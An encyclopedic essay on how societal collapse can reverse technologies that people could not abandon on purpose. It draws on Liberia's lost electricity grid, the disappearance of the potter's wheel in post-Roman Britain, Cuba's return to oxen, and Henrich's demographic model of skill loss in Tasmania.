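# Socioeconomic collapse as a way that irreversible technological change could be reversed

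## What counts as an irreversible technological change, and as a collapse

Some technological changes are practically irreversible because people come to depend on the technology so heavily that nobody could deliberately undo the change. A collapse is a rapid, large loss of a society's political, economic and organisational complexity that lasts for years or longer. It can take such a technology away without anyone choosing it. In many of the collapses that archaeologists and historians have described, people stopped using, making or even understanding things that earlier generations had relied on.

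In an industrial country, electricity runs the hospitals, water pumps, cold stores and payment systems, so no government could carry out a policy of eliminating it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) use electricity as an example in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on how deeply AI might change society, and judge that an attempt to eliminate it now would very probably cause catastrophic loss of life.

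Liberia nonetheless lost its public electricity supply for well over a decade. When its civil war began in 1989, the country's largest power station was the Mount Coffee hydropower plant. According to MCC's *A Brighter Future*, an account by the American aid agency that later worked on the plant, no staff were left to maintain it, water breached the dam and flooded the powerhouse, and the warring factions looted the plant and almost all the grid equipment in and around Monrovia, the capital. IRIN's *LIBERIA* (1999), a special report by a United Nations news service, emphasizes deliberate attack more and dates the blackout in Monrovia to 1992. Neither account describes a decision that Liberia should do without electricity. By the end, only one household in a thousand in Monrovia had access to power, according to the World Bank's *AICD Liberia country report*. The lamps on the city's main streets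 came back on in July 2006, according to World Politics Review's *Under New President, Liberia Seeks to Cement Peace With Economic Gains*.

Liberia's case shows that a long breakdown can remove an electricity grid. But only about 7% of the population had public electricity before the war, some 35,000 customers by the count of Gesto Energy, an energy consultancy. The case is therefore weak evidence of what the same loss would do to a country where nearly everyone depends on a grid.

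### Changes that nobody can undo on purpose

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a societal change practically irreversible when undoing it is beyond what "any motivated group" could manage with the will, knowledge and resources it has. They say "practically" because it is very hard to be sure that a change is irreversible in theory. Their definition draws on an ecological economics paper, *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013), from which they take three marks of an irreversible change: its effects last a long time, revoking it is impossible or extremely costly, and it creates, destroys or impairs something that has no functional equivalent. Verbruggen treats reversibility as a matter of degree, running from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with absolute irreversibility at the far end.

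The test is about what people could undo on purpose. A change that no parliament, movement or company could undo could still be reversed by a breakdown that nobody controls. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone partly allow for this, because their highest category of transformative AI includes technology that could reverse trends people had thought practically irreversible, though the cause they have in mind is a new technology and not a collapse.

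The phrase "any motivated group" is hard to apply when the group is an army. Liberia's factions had the means to wreck the country's main power station, so on a literal reading electricity in Liberia was never practically irreversible. The problem is slightly less serious at a global scale, because it is much harder to name a group that could black out the world, other than a state with a large nuclear arsenal. The group's aims also matter, since someone who wants a society to live without electricity presumably wants the society to survive, and wrecking the power stations does not achieve that.

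Verbruggen defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". This raises a further difficulty, because a city that loses its grid does not thereby recover whatever served it before. In Monrovia in 1999, IRIN reported, residents of one industrial district received piped water twice a week, while people elsewhere bought water from reservoirs that aid trucks filled or pumped it by hand from poorly treated wells. By Verbruggen's standard this is hardly a reversal, since a worse substitute replaced the lost service. Collapse usually removes a technology in this way, whereas a reformer who wanted to return to an earlier way of life would also want to restore what the technology had replaced.

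Lock-in is a related but narrower idea, in which an arrangement persists because switching away from it has become too costly. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the mild example of the QWERTY keyboard, a layout patented for typewriters in 1878 that is still in use after the typewriter. They also count nuclear weapons as a case of lock-in, which seems to stretch the term. States keep nuclear arsenals because they know how to build them and their rivals have them, not because changing to something else would be expensive. A collapse that removed the cost of switching could therefore free people to choose another keyboard, but it might leave the reasons for keeping nuclear weapons much as they were.

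### What counts as a collapse

Discussions of collapse usually start with the archaeologist Joseph Tainter, who holds in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity here includes the number of specialised occupations, the degree of central control, the layers of rank, and the flow of goods and information between a centre and its provinces. Rapid means within a few decades, and Tainter calls slower or milder losses "weakness and decline". A level is established if the society had held it, or been developing towards it, for more than one or two generations. He therefore excludes the Carolingian Empire, which he regards as a failed attempt to build an empire.

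Jared Diamond, a physiologist who writes on environmental history, defines collapse more broadly. In his lecture *Ecological Collapses of Pre-industrial Societies* (Diamond, 2000), he defined it as a drastic local fall in population, complexity, or both. In *Collapse* (Diamond, 2005), he kept that core and added that the fall must cover a considerable area and last for an extended time.

Tainter's and Diamond's definitions differ over population and time. If a plague killed half the people of a country but left its courts, ministries and markets working, Diamond could call this a collapse, provided the population stayed low for long enough. Tainter could not, because he defines collapse as a political process, which a fall in population typically accompanies as cause or consequence. Tainter's definition also depends on how fast the society fell, whereas Diamond's depends on how long it stayed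 down.

Tainter's emphasis on complexity seems the better basis for defining collapse when the question is whether technologies survive. An aqueduct or a power station needs specialists, supplies and someone to coordinate them, and a smaller population that still had all of these could probably keep it running. The definition also needs Diamond's condition on duration, because after a short interruption the same people can restart the same machines. The definition at the start of this section combines the two.

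It excludes several things that people sometimes call collapse:

- Recessions. Diamond's example is the American downturn of 2008, which was temporary and left the country's institutions standing.
- Disasters from which a society recovers. Diamond sets aside the Irish famine of 1846–1851 on the ground that the fall in population was temporary. Tainter describes how earthquakes repeatedly destroyed the palaces of Minoan Crete, and how the Minoans rebuilt them each time, more splendidly, until the final collapse.
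- The loss of an empire. Spain, France and Britain gave up territory across the world, and Tainter points out that their governments at home did not collapse with it.
- Human extinction. Diamond thinks that a definition which required everyone to die would exclude most recognised cases. Extinction would also end every human use of technology at once and leave nobody to rebuild, so the question of what comes back would not arise.

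In the prologue to *Collapse*, Diamond acknowledges that collapses are the extreme form of several milder kinds of decline, and that the line between them is arbitrary.

Not every collapse causes a loss of technology. After the Western Chou dynasty fell in 771 BC, Chinese unity broke down for about five centuries, yet Tainter records many technical and economic developments from that period, along with some of China's main schools of philosophy. But he finds that after a collapse, both portable tools and fixed works such as water systems generally revert to simpler forms that people can build and maintain locally, without a bureaucracy that no longer exists.

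### Four respects in which a change can be reversed

Reversing a technological change may mean undoing the use of a technology, the capacity to make it, the knowledge of it, or its effects on how people live. A collapse may undo any of these without the others.

People can stop using a technology within weeks. Tainter quotes Stanley Casson, an eyewitness in Istanbul in 1918, after Turkish authority had disintegrated. The civil authorities had stopped doing their jobs for about three weeks, and by then the electricity supply was intermittent, the drains had failed, and abandoned trams littered the roads. Three weeks is far too short to count as a collapse in itself, and the trams were still there to be used if someone restored the power.

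A society can lose the capacity to make something while still knowing how to make it. In the centuries after about 1200 BC, as the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell one after another, trade declined. Tainter mentions one scholar's suggestion that the Greeks later came to prefer iron tools because of a sharp decline in the trade in copper and tin, the metals used to make bronze. If that is right, smiths who knew how to make bronze could not get enough of the metals.

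Greece also lost the knowledge of writing in the same collapse. Before the palaces fell, their clerks wrote in a script called Linear B, largely to keep accounts of goods coming in and going out.

Southern Mesopotamia is an example of a technology's social effects being reversed while the technique survived. Irrigation had supported dense settlement and cities there for millennia. Some time between the seventh and tenth centuries AD the region suffered a major collapse, and by the eleventh or twelfth the occupied area had shrunk to about 6% of what it had been 500 years earlier. Weirs remained in use around Baghdad, but across much of the plain the urban life that depended on irrigation was gone for centuries, and the land belonged mainly to nomads until the modern era.

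In each respect the reversal may be local or global. Liberia's was local, so other countries could help to undo it. Liberians with money ran generators throughout, and from 2006 foreign donors, including the United States and the World Bank, supported the installation of diesel generators and a basic grid in Monrovia, according to PPIAF, an infrastructure advisory body. American, European and Saudi money then paid for the repair of Mount Coffee, according to AFP's *Liberia hydro plant powers businesses left in dark by war*. Diamond says in his lecture that when an older society with neighbours disintegrated, an intact neighbour usually conquered or absorbed it. A global collapse would leave no intact neighbour. Diamond's analogy for such a collapse is Easter Island, which was cut off from other societies. On his account the islanders felled all their trees and so could no longer build the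 canoes they needed for deep-sea fishing. Other scholars dispute this history and blame European diseases and slave raids for much more of the damage, so the analogy is more useful as an illustration of isolation than as evidence.

A reversal may also be temporary or lasting. Monrovia went without public power for about fourteen years, while the cities of the Mesopotamian plain stayed empty for centuries. Liberia's electricity supply eventually grew past its old level. About 35% of the population had access by 2024, according to World Bank figures cited by the reference publisher EBSCO. The increase from the pre-war 7% is clear enough, although the comparison is rough because the earlier figure covers only public supply.

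### What holds a technology in place

Whether a collapse removes a technology, and for how long, depends on what was keeping it there. Five supports do most of the work:

- Markets and supplies provide the fuel, parts and materials that the technology uses up, and the customers who pay for it.
- Living skills are what allow people to build, run and repair it, and they learn many of these by practice alongside others who already have them.
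- Increasing returns make a technology more worth adopting the more others have adopted it, so that anyone who leaves it alone pays a penalty.
- Rivalry between states or firms means that whoever gives up a useful technology first risks falling behind those who keep it.
- Dependent lives make removal intolerable, because people would die or lose their livelihoods before a substitute was ready.

A motivated group that wants to abolish a technology has to overcome all of these together. A collapse weakens them unevenly. Markets and supplies tend to fail early. Tainter describes long-distance and local trade both shrinking, and people relying on what they can produce nearby. Increasing returns weaken as users drop out, since a network with few members offers little to those who remain. Skills can last longer, until the people who have them die or stop practising.

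Rivalry often survives a collapse, and sometimes it gets worse. In Tainter's summary of past cases, small states emerge in the formerly unified territory and fight for control of it, as the Chinese states did after the Western Chou. The survivors therefore have good reason to keep any weapon or tool that gives them an advantage in such a contest.

Dependence differs from the other supports because a collapse can take away the technology and leave the need for it. Two years after the first phase of Liberia's war had ended, a human rights advocate in Monrovia told IRIN that the city needed power to pipe its water. Such needs prevent anybody from abolishing the technology before a collapse and give people a reason to rebuild it afterwards, unless those who had the need have died or moved away, as most of them had in southern Mesopotamia.

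## How the loss of markets, supplies and public order takes technologies out of use

A breakdown usually takes a technology out of use by cutting off its supplies and paying customers, often while the equipment still works and people still know how to run it. In May 2026, the head of Cuba's state farming group said rice growers were working with oxen again because they had machines but not enough fuel to run them, according to CiberCuba's *Agricultura cubana vuelve a los bueyes y molinos de viento* (2026).

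### From lost customers to simpler methods

The process often starts when trade shrinks. Goods travel less far because merchants avoid roads where they expect robbery, or because coins become scarce, and specialists lose customers. Suppose a potter has to sell 2,000 pots a year to make a living, and each household buys five. He needs 400 households within reach. If only 100 can still reach the workshop, he can't live on a quarter of his old sales, so he gives up pottery and farms, and those 100 households lose their supply too. A moderate fall in trade can therefore end a craft in a district.

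Each specialist who stops working makes it harder for the others to continue. A quarry needs iron tools, a smith needs charcoal, and both need someone to build carts. Parts and fuel from far away become expensive or stop arriving. People who have lost their work will accept very low pay, so labour becomes cheap relative to machines. A slow method that uses a lot of labour and few bought inputs then makes more sense, even for someone who owns a good machine.

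This process can start with different losses. Roman Britain lost its government and its markets, while Cuba lost its fuel but kept its government.

### Roman Britain

Lowland Britain in AD 300 was as Roman as any province of the empire. In the generations on either side of 400, its towns, money economy and working state all collapsed, according to a description of the historian Robin Fleming's book *The Material Fall of Roman Britain* in Boston College's *School Notes* (2021). The state had done much to keep trade moving by paying soldiers and officials in coin, taking some of that coin back in taxes, and moving supplies to the army over long distances. When Rome stopped paying an army in Britain in the early fifth century, new coins largely stopped arriving.

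Pottery is the best evidence of what happened next, because broken pots last so long in the ground. In *A Return to Prehistory?*, the archaeologist and historian Ward-Perkins (2005) describes how the art of making pots on a wheel disappeared from the whole of Britain in the early fifth century and did not return for almost 300 years. He also lists building in mortared stone or brick among the lost skills, but allows that people may have given this up because it belonged to a Roman style of display. That explanation does not fit the potter's wheel, which people used to make thin-walled pots quickly, not to show that they were Roman. Ward-Perkins presumes that the wheel vanished because too few buyers remained to support a specialist potter, though he admits that this is "hard to credit".

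Rich finds from the same period support his explanation. In the early seventh century an East Anglian ruler was buried at Sutton Hoo with gold jewellery that craftsmen in Britain had made to a very high standard. The grave also held a wheel-turned pottery bottle that was probably imported and prized, though a Roman peasant might have owned one like it. A single king could support a goldsmith, but a potter needed hundreds of ordinary households as customers, so fine craftsmanship survived while cheap goods made in bulk disappeared.

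Fleming's longer list of skills that largely disappeared includes iron and copper smelting, plank sawing, quarrying, tanning and commercial butchery. *Britain after Rome*, a London Review of Books review of an earlier book by Fleming, reports that the loss of iron left people without nails, so they stopped wearing hobnailed boots and buried their dead without coffins. At Cadbury in Somerset, people dug up cremation urns from 200-year-old cemeteries and used them for cooking.

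Ward-Perkins also claims that Britain's economy sank below its pre-Roman level. In the late Iron Age, southern Britain had regional pottery industries, silver coins and a trade in wine from Gaul. It had none of these reliably in the fifth and sixth centuries, and returned to its earlier level only around AD 700, with a wheel-turned pottery industry at Ipswich, new silver coins and trading towns on the coast.

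He attributes the depth of the fall to specialisation. In a passage from his book reproduced in Laudator Temporis Acti's *The Danger of Specialization* (2021), he argues that good, cheap Roman wares had put local makers out of business and so destroyed the skills and small networks of the Iron Age. When the big producers failed, people could not immediately return to making things for themselves, because nobody nearby had done so for generations. He thinks an economy of simple, separate districts would have come through the same troubles damaged but recognisable.

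This argument explains well why Britain fell below its own Iron Age level, but not why it fell lower than Italy. The Mediterranean economy was more specialised than Britain's, so on this argument alone it should have been at least as helpless, yet some of its trade, coinage and regional industries survived. Ward-Perkins answers that the Mediterranean fell just as far, but from a higher starting point. Britain's more complete loss of its coins and its state may also have mattered, because it would have left even the simplest local potter without customers.

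### What the physical evidence settles

Ward-Perkins argues in *The Disappearance of Comfort* (Oxford University Press, 2005) that the archaeology does not fit the view of many historians that Rome did not fall. As he summarises their view in *The End of The Roman Empire*, another excerpt from the same book, the empire peacefully accommodated the barbarians as its defenders, and Roman culture slowly changed into something new. Under Roman rule, a north Italian peasant might eat off tableware from near Naples, keep oil or wine in a North African jar and sleep under a tiled roof. The West did not see pottery of that quality, in those quantities and so widely spread, again until perhaps the fourteenth century.

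The decline in pottery varied a good deal by region. Potters in southern Italy and the Rhineland went on using the wheel and selling fairly widely through the seventh century, and North African workshops kept exporting tableware, though to fewer and richer places. Even so, Ward-Perkins knows of no part of the post-Roman West where the range of pots matched that of Roman times. He thinks the total quantity also fell dramatically, but that this is very difficult to prove conclusively.

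Lead in Greenland ice dates changes in metal production much more exactly, although the date doesn't fit easily with the story of Britain. Roman smelters got silver from lead ores, the furnaces put lead into the air, and some of it fell on Greenland with the snow. McConnell, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars*, melted 423 metres of an ice core and measured the lead in it continuously, at about twelve readings a year for the Roman period. They dated each reading to within a year or two by counting yearly layers, then estimated Europe's lead emissions with a model of the winds. Those estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, so the timing of changes is more reliable than the absolute amounts.

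Emissions fell when wars reached the Spanish mines and generally recovered once the fighting ended. They rose under the early emperors to nearly four times their level during the civil wars of the late Republic. They then fell sharply with the Antonine plague, which began in AD 165, and stayed low for more than 500 years, until large-scale mining resumed in France and Derbyshire around 750.

The big fall in lead emissions therefore came more than two centuries before Britain's collapse. In 300, Britain was still thoroughly Roman, with potters, builders and smiths at work, though emissions had been low for over a century. One reason for this mismatch is that most of the lead came from elsewhere, mainly Spain. Another is that lead emissions track silver production, and by the late third century the Roman state had debased its silver coins to under 4% silver and was moving to gold and copper.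 The record doesn't measure iron directly. *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives*, a separate study of peat bogs, found that its index of lead emissions fell by a further third between the late Roman period and the early Middle Ages. It lists plague, a colder climate and the weakening of Roman institutions as likely causes, though their relative importance is still disputed.

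The ice record is still useful evidence of how an industry declines. McConnell and colleagues think that the plague killed miners, drove others to flee and reduced demand for the metal, and the industry then stayed small for centuries. The record also suggests a limit to the chain described above, in which labour becomes cheap because most people survive the breakdown and lose their jobs. A plague leaves fewer workers, so labour need not become cheap.

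Some of the disagreement about Britain is over what to call the change. A review of Fleming's book, also titled *The Material Fall of Roman Britain, 300–525 CE* (2023), points out that most households in Roman Britain never had stone buildings, and that the book judges the later period by Roman objects. The reviewer suggests that one could argue for a change rather than a fall, since people built a new material world afterwards. Some of them may have used vessels of wood or leather, which rot. Even so, the finds show that people in Britain stopped using several ordinary and useful techniques, including the potter's wheel, for many generations, though they don't show how people worshipped, what they called themselves or whether they felt poorer.

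### Cuba's oxen

Cuba after 1990 is a well-documented modern example of what happens when fuel and parts stop arriving. It does not meet the definition of a collapse, because the government stayed in control and organised the shift away from machinery.

Cuba had mechanised its farms quickly with Soviet help. Its fleet grew from 9,000 tractors in 1960 to 70,000 in 1990, according to United Nations figures cited in *An Examination of Cuba's Non-Sugar Agricultural Sector (1959–1990)* (Portuondo Botta, 2026), and some counts for the 1980s exceed 90,000. In 1989 about 85% of Cuba's trade was with socialist countries. When the Soviet bloc broke up, fuel imports fell to about a third of their previous level. With Soviet oil deliveries seriously disrupted, the agriculture ministry stopped using 10,000 tractors on livestock and forestry farms and brought in horse carts and oxen, according to the Los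 Angeles Times' *Cuba Idles Tractors Due to Fuel Shortage*. It exempted sugar cane, so the remaining fuel went to the country's main export.

The number of oxen in Cuba fell from 500,000 in 1960 to 163,000 in 1990, then rose to 380,000 in the late 1990s, according to the historian David Edgerton, who writes that the oxen replaced 40,000 tractors. Marginal Revolution's *The legacy of Fidel Castro* (2007) quotes the passage.

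The oxen can have replaced only a small part of the tractors' work, unless the tractors had stood idle most of the time. The increase comes to about 108,000 pairs of oxen, or fewer than three pairs for each tractor. *El tractor y la tracción animal* (Suárez, Ríos and Sotto, 2005) found in a comparison of Cuban farms that a tractor covers 3 to 7 hectares a day and a pair of oxen 0.2. At those rates, a tractor does the work of 15 to 35 pairs.

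Oxen were nonetheless a sensible choice at Cuban prices. Suárez and colleagues put the cost of working a hectare at 100 pesos with a tractor and 30 to 50 with oxen, and oxen required no foreign currency. But oxen took longer, so they were cheaper only on smaller farms, up to about 11 hectares a year for ploughing and about 25 for farm work in general.

A rough calculation shows how far prices have since moved. The study's averages are 25 hours per hectare with oxen and 2 to 3 with a tractor, so the tractor saves about 22 hours. Leave aside repairs and feed, and suppose the job takes 15 litres of diesel, a plausible figure for ploughing. The tractor then pays only if

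price of a litre × 15 < hourly wage × 22,

which means that a litre has to cost less than about an hour and a half of pay. In 2026 a litre cost around half the average monthly wage in the public sector, according to The Straits Times' *Tractors out, oxen in for fuel-starved Cuban farms*. That is something like 90 hours of pay. Even if farm hands earned ten times the public wage, oxen would win easily.

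The same report describes Alexander Quesada, a farmer near Havana whose tractor, a government reward for high yields, now sits in the shed. He used to sell salad rocket to restaurants that served tourists. With the tourists gone, he grows cassava and sweet potatoes that his neighbours can afford. His 8-hectare farm is small enough for oxen to plough.

Large farms cannot replace tractors with oxen. By February 2026, the province of Santiago de Cuba had stopped all mechanised ploughing. It had 8,000 ox teams and needed 11,000, according to Diario Libre's *Cuba recurre a yuntas de bueyes en el campo ante grave crisis* (2026). The provincial official in charge said ox teams could never cover two areas of more than 7,000 hectares each. At 0.2 hectares a day, ploughing one of them in 60 working days would take nearly 600 teams, each needing a driver and feed.

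Going back to animals also requires skills and supplies. Suárez and colleagues found that oxen were hard to reintroduce in districts where tractors had always predominated, while tobacco growers had never given them up. In a press report reposted by Economia Cubana (2009), a Cuban official said that using more oxen would require better pay for drivers, trainers and blacksmiths. According to the report, horseshoes had been scarce since 1960. In 2026 Santiago province was setting up farms to break in oxen. It also wanted to breed mules but could not find enough mares within the province.

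Cuba partly reversed this shift from tractors to oxen, then had to repeat it. By 2009 it had 265,120 oxen ready for work, well below the late-1990s figure if the two counts cover the same animals. Imports of farm machinery rose from $11.4 million in 2005, according to Cuba Standard (2017), although Raúl Castro told parliament in 2008 to forget about tractors and work basically with oxen. Gulf Today's *Oxen and horses put back to work in Cuba* (2019) describes how, by December 2019, a new fuel shortage had put oxen back on fields that tractors had ploughed. The American fuel blockade of 2026 then made matters much worse.

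Cuba's farm output has fallen most where it depended most on imports. By Portuondo Botta's figures, the country produced 2% as much poultry meat in 2024 as in 1985, and about 8% as much pork. The industrial farms that produced the earlier totals relied on imported feed, which came to over a million tonnes in 1990. By contrast, output of root crops and vegetables has more than doubled since 1975. Shortages of fuel and feed are not the whole explanation, since farmers also blame officials who make it hard to get land, but the pattern is what one would expect if the kinds of farming that survive are those that need fewer bought inputs.

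### Mongolia's new herders

In Mongolia, cheap labour mattered more than the price of fuel. Soviet aid ended around 1990, state enterprises laid off their workers, and the government divided the collective farms' animals among private owners. People who had worked in factories, offices and mines took up herding because they had no other way to make a living. By 2000, Mongolia had almost three times as many herders as in 1990.

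They could do this because herding requires few supplies. FAO, the United Nations agency for food and agriculture, describes it as a system of hardy local animals that needs few inputs other than the herders' work and skill. Herding had also never died out in the country, so newcomers could learn from relatives who still did it.

The old way of life did not fully return. Camels, the traditional pack animals, fell from about 558,000 in 1989 to 257,000 in 2003, while goats roughly doubled, largely because Chinese buyers paid cash for cashmere. Some modern equipment, the motor-pumped well, did go out of use in some areas. FAO found considerable areas of pasture undergrazed because their water supplies had broken down or because they were too far from services. A herder can look after animals alone, but a well with a motor pump needs fuel, parts and someone responsible for it.

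Severe winters between 1999 and 2002, and again in 2009–2010, killed millions of animals and pushed many families towards the capital. The return to herding has since been partly reversed without any ban. IntelliNews' *The economics of herding in Mongolia* reports that herders spend much of their income on sending their children to school in the towns, and that those who go on to university rarely come back. It predicts that the number of herding households will keep falling. Debt adds to the pressure, since 40% of herders had a loan in 2019. But the national herd is still far larger than in 1990.

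### Phones in Somalia and solar panels in Yemen

In Somalia, collapse helped mobile phones to spread. The central government fell in 1991, and fighting and looting wrecked the state telephone system. Over the next decade, private companies built mobile networks with imported equipment, with no ministry to license them and no state monopoly to compete with. Calls became cheap by African standards, and Somalis later began using their phones for most everyday payments.

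A phone company could operate without a state because a mobile network has few places to protect. Thieves can dig up copper lines anywhere along their route, but a mast and its generator stand on one plot, where a company can post guards and make a deal with the local clan. There were also customers who could pay, many of them families who received money from relatives abroad and wanted to speak to them.

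The companies did less well at tasks that required cooperation. For years many of them did not connect their networks, so people carried several phones or SIM cards to reach everyone they knew. Mobile phones were also spreading across Africa in those years under governments of every kind, so their arrival in Somalia can't be credited to the collapse. The case shows that this kind of network can grow without a state, and the loss of a state monopoly may have made room for it.

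The public electricity supply failed across much of Yemen in 2015, when war damaged the power lines and fuel ran short. Households began to buy solar panels, and within a few years probably more than half had at least one. Traders imported the panels, mostly from China, and local electricians learned to install them. World panel prices had fallen steeply in the years before the war, which helped.

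A small solar panel with a battery can run lamps, a phone charger and perhaps a television, but not a cement works or a city's water pumps. Cheap batteries also often wear out within a couple of years. Yemenis therefore replaced part of what the grid had supplied and went without much of the rest. Monrovia's residents had done something similar with private generators, though these needed a steady supply of fuel.

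### Which technologies a breakdown favours

Oxen, herds, mobile masts and solar panels are modular. They come in small units that work independently, so a family or firm can start with one, and the failure of one does not stop the rest. Buyers can afford the first unit without help from a bank or a ministry. These technologies also need little upkeep and little coordination with strangers. Public grids and thousand-hectare state farms lack all of these properties, and they were among the first to fail.

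Roman Britain shows that these properties are not sufficient. Few devices are cheaper or simpler than a potter's wheel. One person can run it without fuel, and a carpenter can make another. Yet it disappeared from Britain for almost 300 years after Roman rule ended, while Somalia's far more complicated phone networks grew without a government. The difference seems to be demand. A wheel is worth having only for someone who makes pots by the hundred, and a family that needs five a year can shape them by hand. Somali phone companies had plenty of customers who could pay. So a technology, however simple, also has to be worth using at the level of demand that remains after the breakdown.

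A technology that is easy to run can also be hard to make. Herds of cattle and goats produce their own replacements, including the young males that farmers castrate and train as oxen. Solar panels and phone masts come from some of the world's most complex factories, and Yemenis and Somalis could choose them only because those factories were in countries at peace. If the breakdown had been global, a panel already on a roof might have kept working for twenty years or more, but its battery would have failed much sooner, with no imported replacement available.

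## How skills and knowledge are lost, and how many people it takes to keep them

A technology that has gone out of use becomes much harder to restore once the people who could make or run it have died without teaching anyone. One generation without apprentices is enough to end a craft. The last wheel potters of Roman Britain may have remembered their craft after their customers had gone, but few young people would spend years learning a trade that could not support a family.

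Written instructions only partly preserve a skill, because much of any skill is know-how that nobody has fully written down. People learn this tacit knowledge through practice and contact with others who have it.

### A model of how skills decay

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Henrich (2004) proposed a model of how many learners it takes to preserve a skill. Suppose N people are learning to make fishing nets, and each tries to copy the best net-maker. Most do worse than she does, because they can see what she does but have to guess why. A few do better, by luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those.

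Average skill rises or falls depending on two amounts:

- The lead of the best practitioner over the average. Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good performers. If β measures how widely results vary, the best of N people is on average β ln N better than the mean.
- The loss in copying. Learners' results follow a curve of the same shape, whose peak lies a distance α below the person they copied. The long upper tail raises their average above the peak by βε, where ε is a constant of about 0.577. The average learner therefore ends up α − βε below the best practitioner.

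Subtracting the loss from the lead gives the change in each generation:

change in average skill = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Skill holds steady when this is zero, which happens at a critical number of learners:

N* = exp(α/β − ε)

The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to copy. At a ratio of 6, about one learner in 400 surpasses the person they copied, and at 9, about one in 8,100 does. The critical number of people is a little over half of 400 or 8,100, respectively, which is enough for a learner to surpass the person they copied about once every two generations.

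The table shows what happens to a simple and a complex skill when the number of learners falls from 10,000 to 1,000. Changes are per generation, in units of β.

| Skill | α/β | Learners needed | Change with 10,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 | about 227 | +3.8 | +1.5 |
| Complex | 9 | about 4,550 | +0.8 | −1.5 |

The simple skill keeps improving, though more slowly, while the complex one starts to decay. Henrich expects the decay to stop once people fall back on a version simple enough for a group of their size to maintain. By his formula, 1,000 learners can maintain skills with a ratio of up to about 7.5.

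N is the number of people who learn from one another, which can differ from the number who live in a place. A breakdown can therefore reduce N without killing anybody. If potters stop travelling, a country with 10,000 of them can split into ten districts, each with an N of 1,000.

The exact thresholds are only illustrations, because they depend heavily on α/β. Raising this ratio from 9 to 12 raises the critical number from about 4,550 to about 91,000. Henrich had no measurements of α and β for real tools, but he hoped that experimental archaeologists would make them.

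The thresholds also depend on whom people learn from. Henrich finds that if only a proportion p of learning comes from the best practitioner and the rest from parents, every change is slower but the critical number is unchanged. This seems to hold only if children lose no skill, on average, when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as other learners do, the critical number rises from N* to roughly N* to the power 1/p. With half of all learning coming from parents, the simple skill would then need about 51,000 learners instead of 227. This could matter a good deal after a collapse, when people who no longer travel have to learn from whoever is at home.

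### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the rising sea cut them off. When Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 km north across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and sewn bark canoes.

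Bone tools are the clearest loss. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about 7,000 years old, but only one for every fifteen in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappear from the record around 3,500 years ago. Some were probably used to make warm clothing, and the Tasmanians Europeans met wore wallaby skins slung over their shoulders, with grease or ochre on their bare skin. Over the same millennia, their stone tools became somewhat smaller and finer. The model predicts this mixture of loss and improvement when a population falls below the critical number for its hardest skills but stays above the number for easier ones.

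Henrich estimates that the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians alive at European contact included 800 to 1,000 potential learners for any one craft. He halves the population because men and women did different work, then excludes children and, for the lower figure, old people.

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave these things up for good reasons. One has suggested that grease protected people from the weather better than clothes did. Henrich responds that foragers in Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, also lived on seals, birds and shellfish, in a harsher climate, yet had sewn capes, fishing nets and bows. Their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven different tools to make. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. This is good evidence against the claim that such equipment is pointless on a cold, wet coast, but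 a comparison of two places can't show that population made the difference.

He also cites the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on islands off northern Australia who had little contact with the mainland. They tie with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting equipment among 23 foraging peoples. But tropical foragers tend to have simpler equipment than temperate ones anyway, so this is weaker evidence than it first appears.

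The decline at Rocky Cape took thousands of years, whereas Britain lost the potter's wheel within a few decades. Slow copying errors are therefore unlikely to explain why a technology disappears during a collapse. Henrich's model seems more useful for explaining why a small, isolated population doesn't get the technology back. He suggests that clever individuals may have reinvented some of the lost tools many times, but each improvement faded because there were so few people to copy from.

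### Experiments and objections

Several teams have tested the idea in the laboratory. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The students saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then made their own over a series of rounds, learning from the others in their group. Larger groups more often kept both skills, and their knowledge deteriorated less.

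A study by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, which Nature reported alongside Derex's, came closer to imitating a collapse. They trained a first generation of experts to tie a set of knots, and each later generation learned from the one before. The skill was lost faster when learners could watch only one member of the previous generation than when they could watch five. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi had 80 people solve jigsaw puzzles, alone or in groups of three, and pass on what they had learned. Only the groups improved from one generation to the next.

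Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed Derex's data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. The result depends on the measure, because a group of sixteen makes eight times as many attempts as a pair and so will tend to produce the best single net even if nobody learns from anyone else. The knot experiment is less open to this objection, because all the final learners who had watched five people outperformed those who had watched one. Still, these experiments used small groups of volunteers doing short tasks, so we can't infer from them whether a real craft needs 200 people or 20,000.

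In 2016, Krist Vaesen and three colleagues made the broadest criticism of models that link population size to technological development. Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016) summarises their argument that no archaeological data show population size directly affecting how fast technology develops, and that the Tasmanian evidence conflicts with the models' predictions. The same four researchers extended the argument to the rest of the Old Stone Age in *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016).

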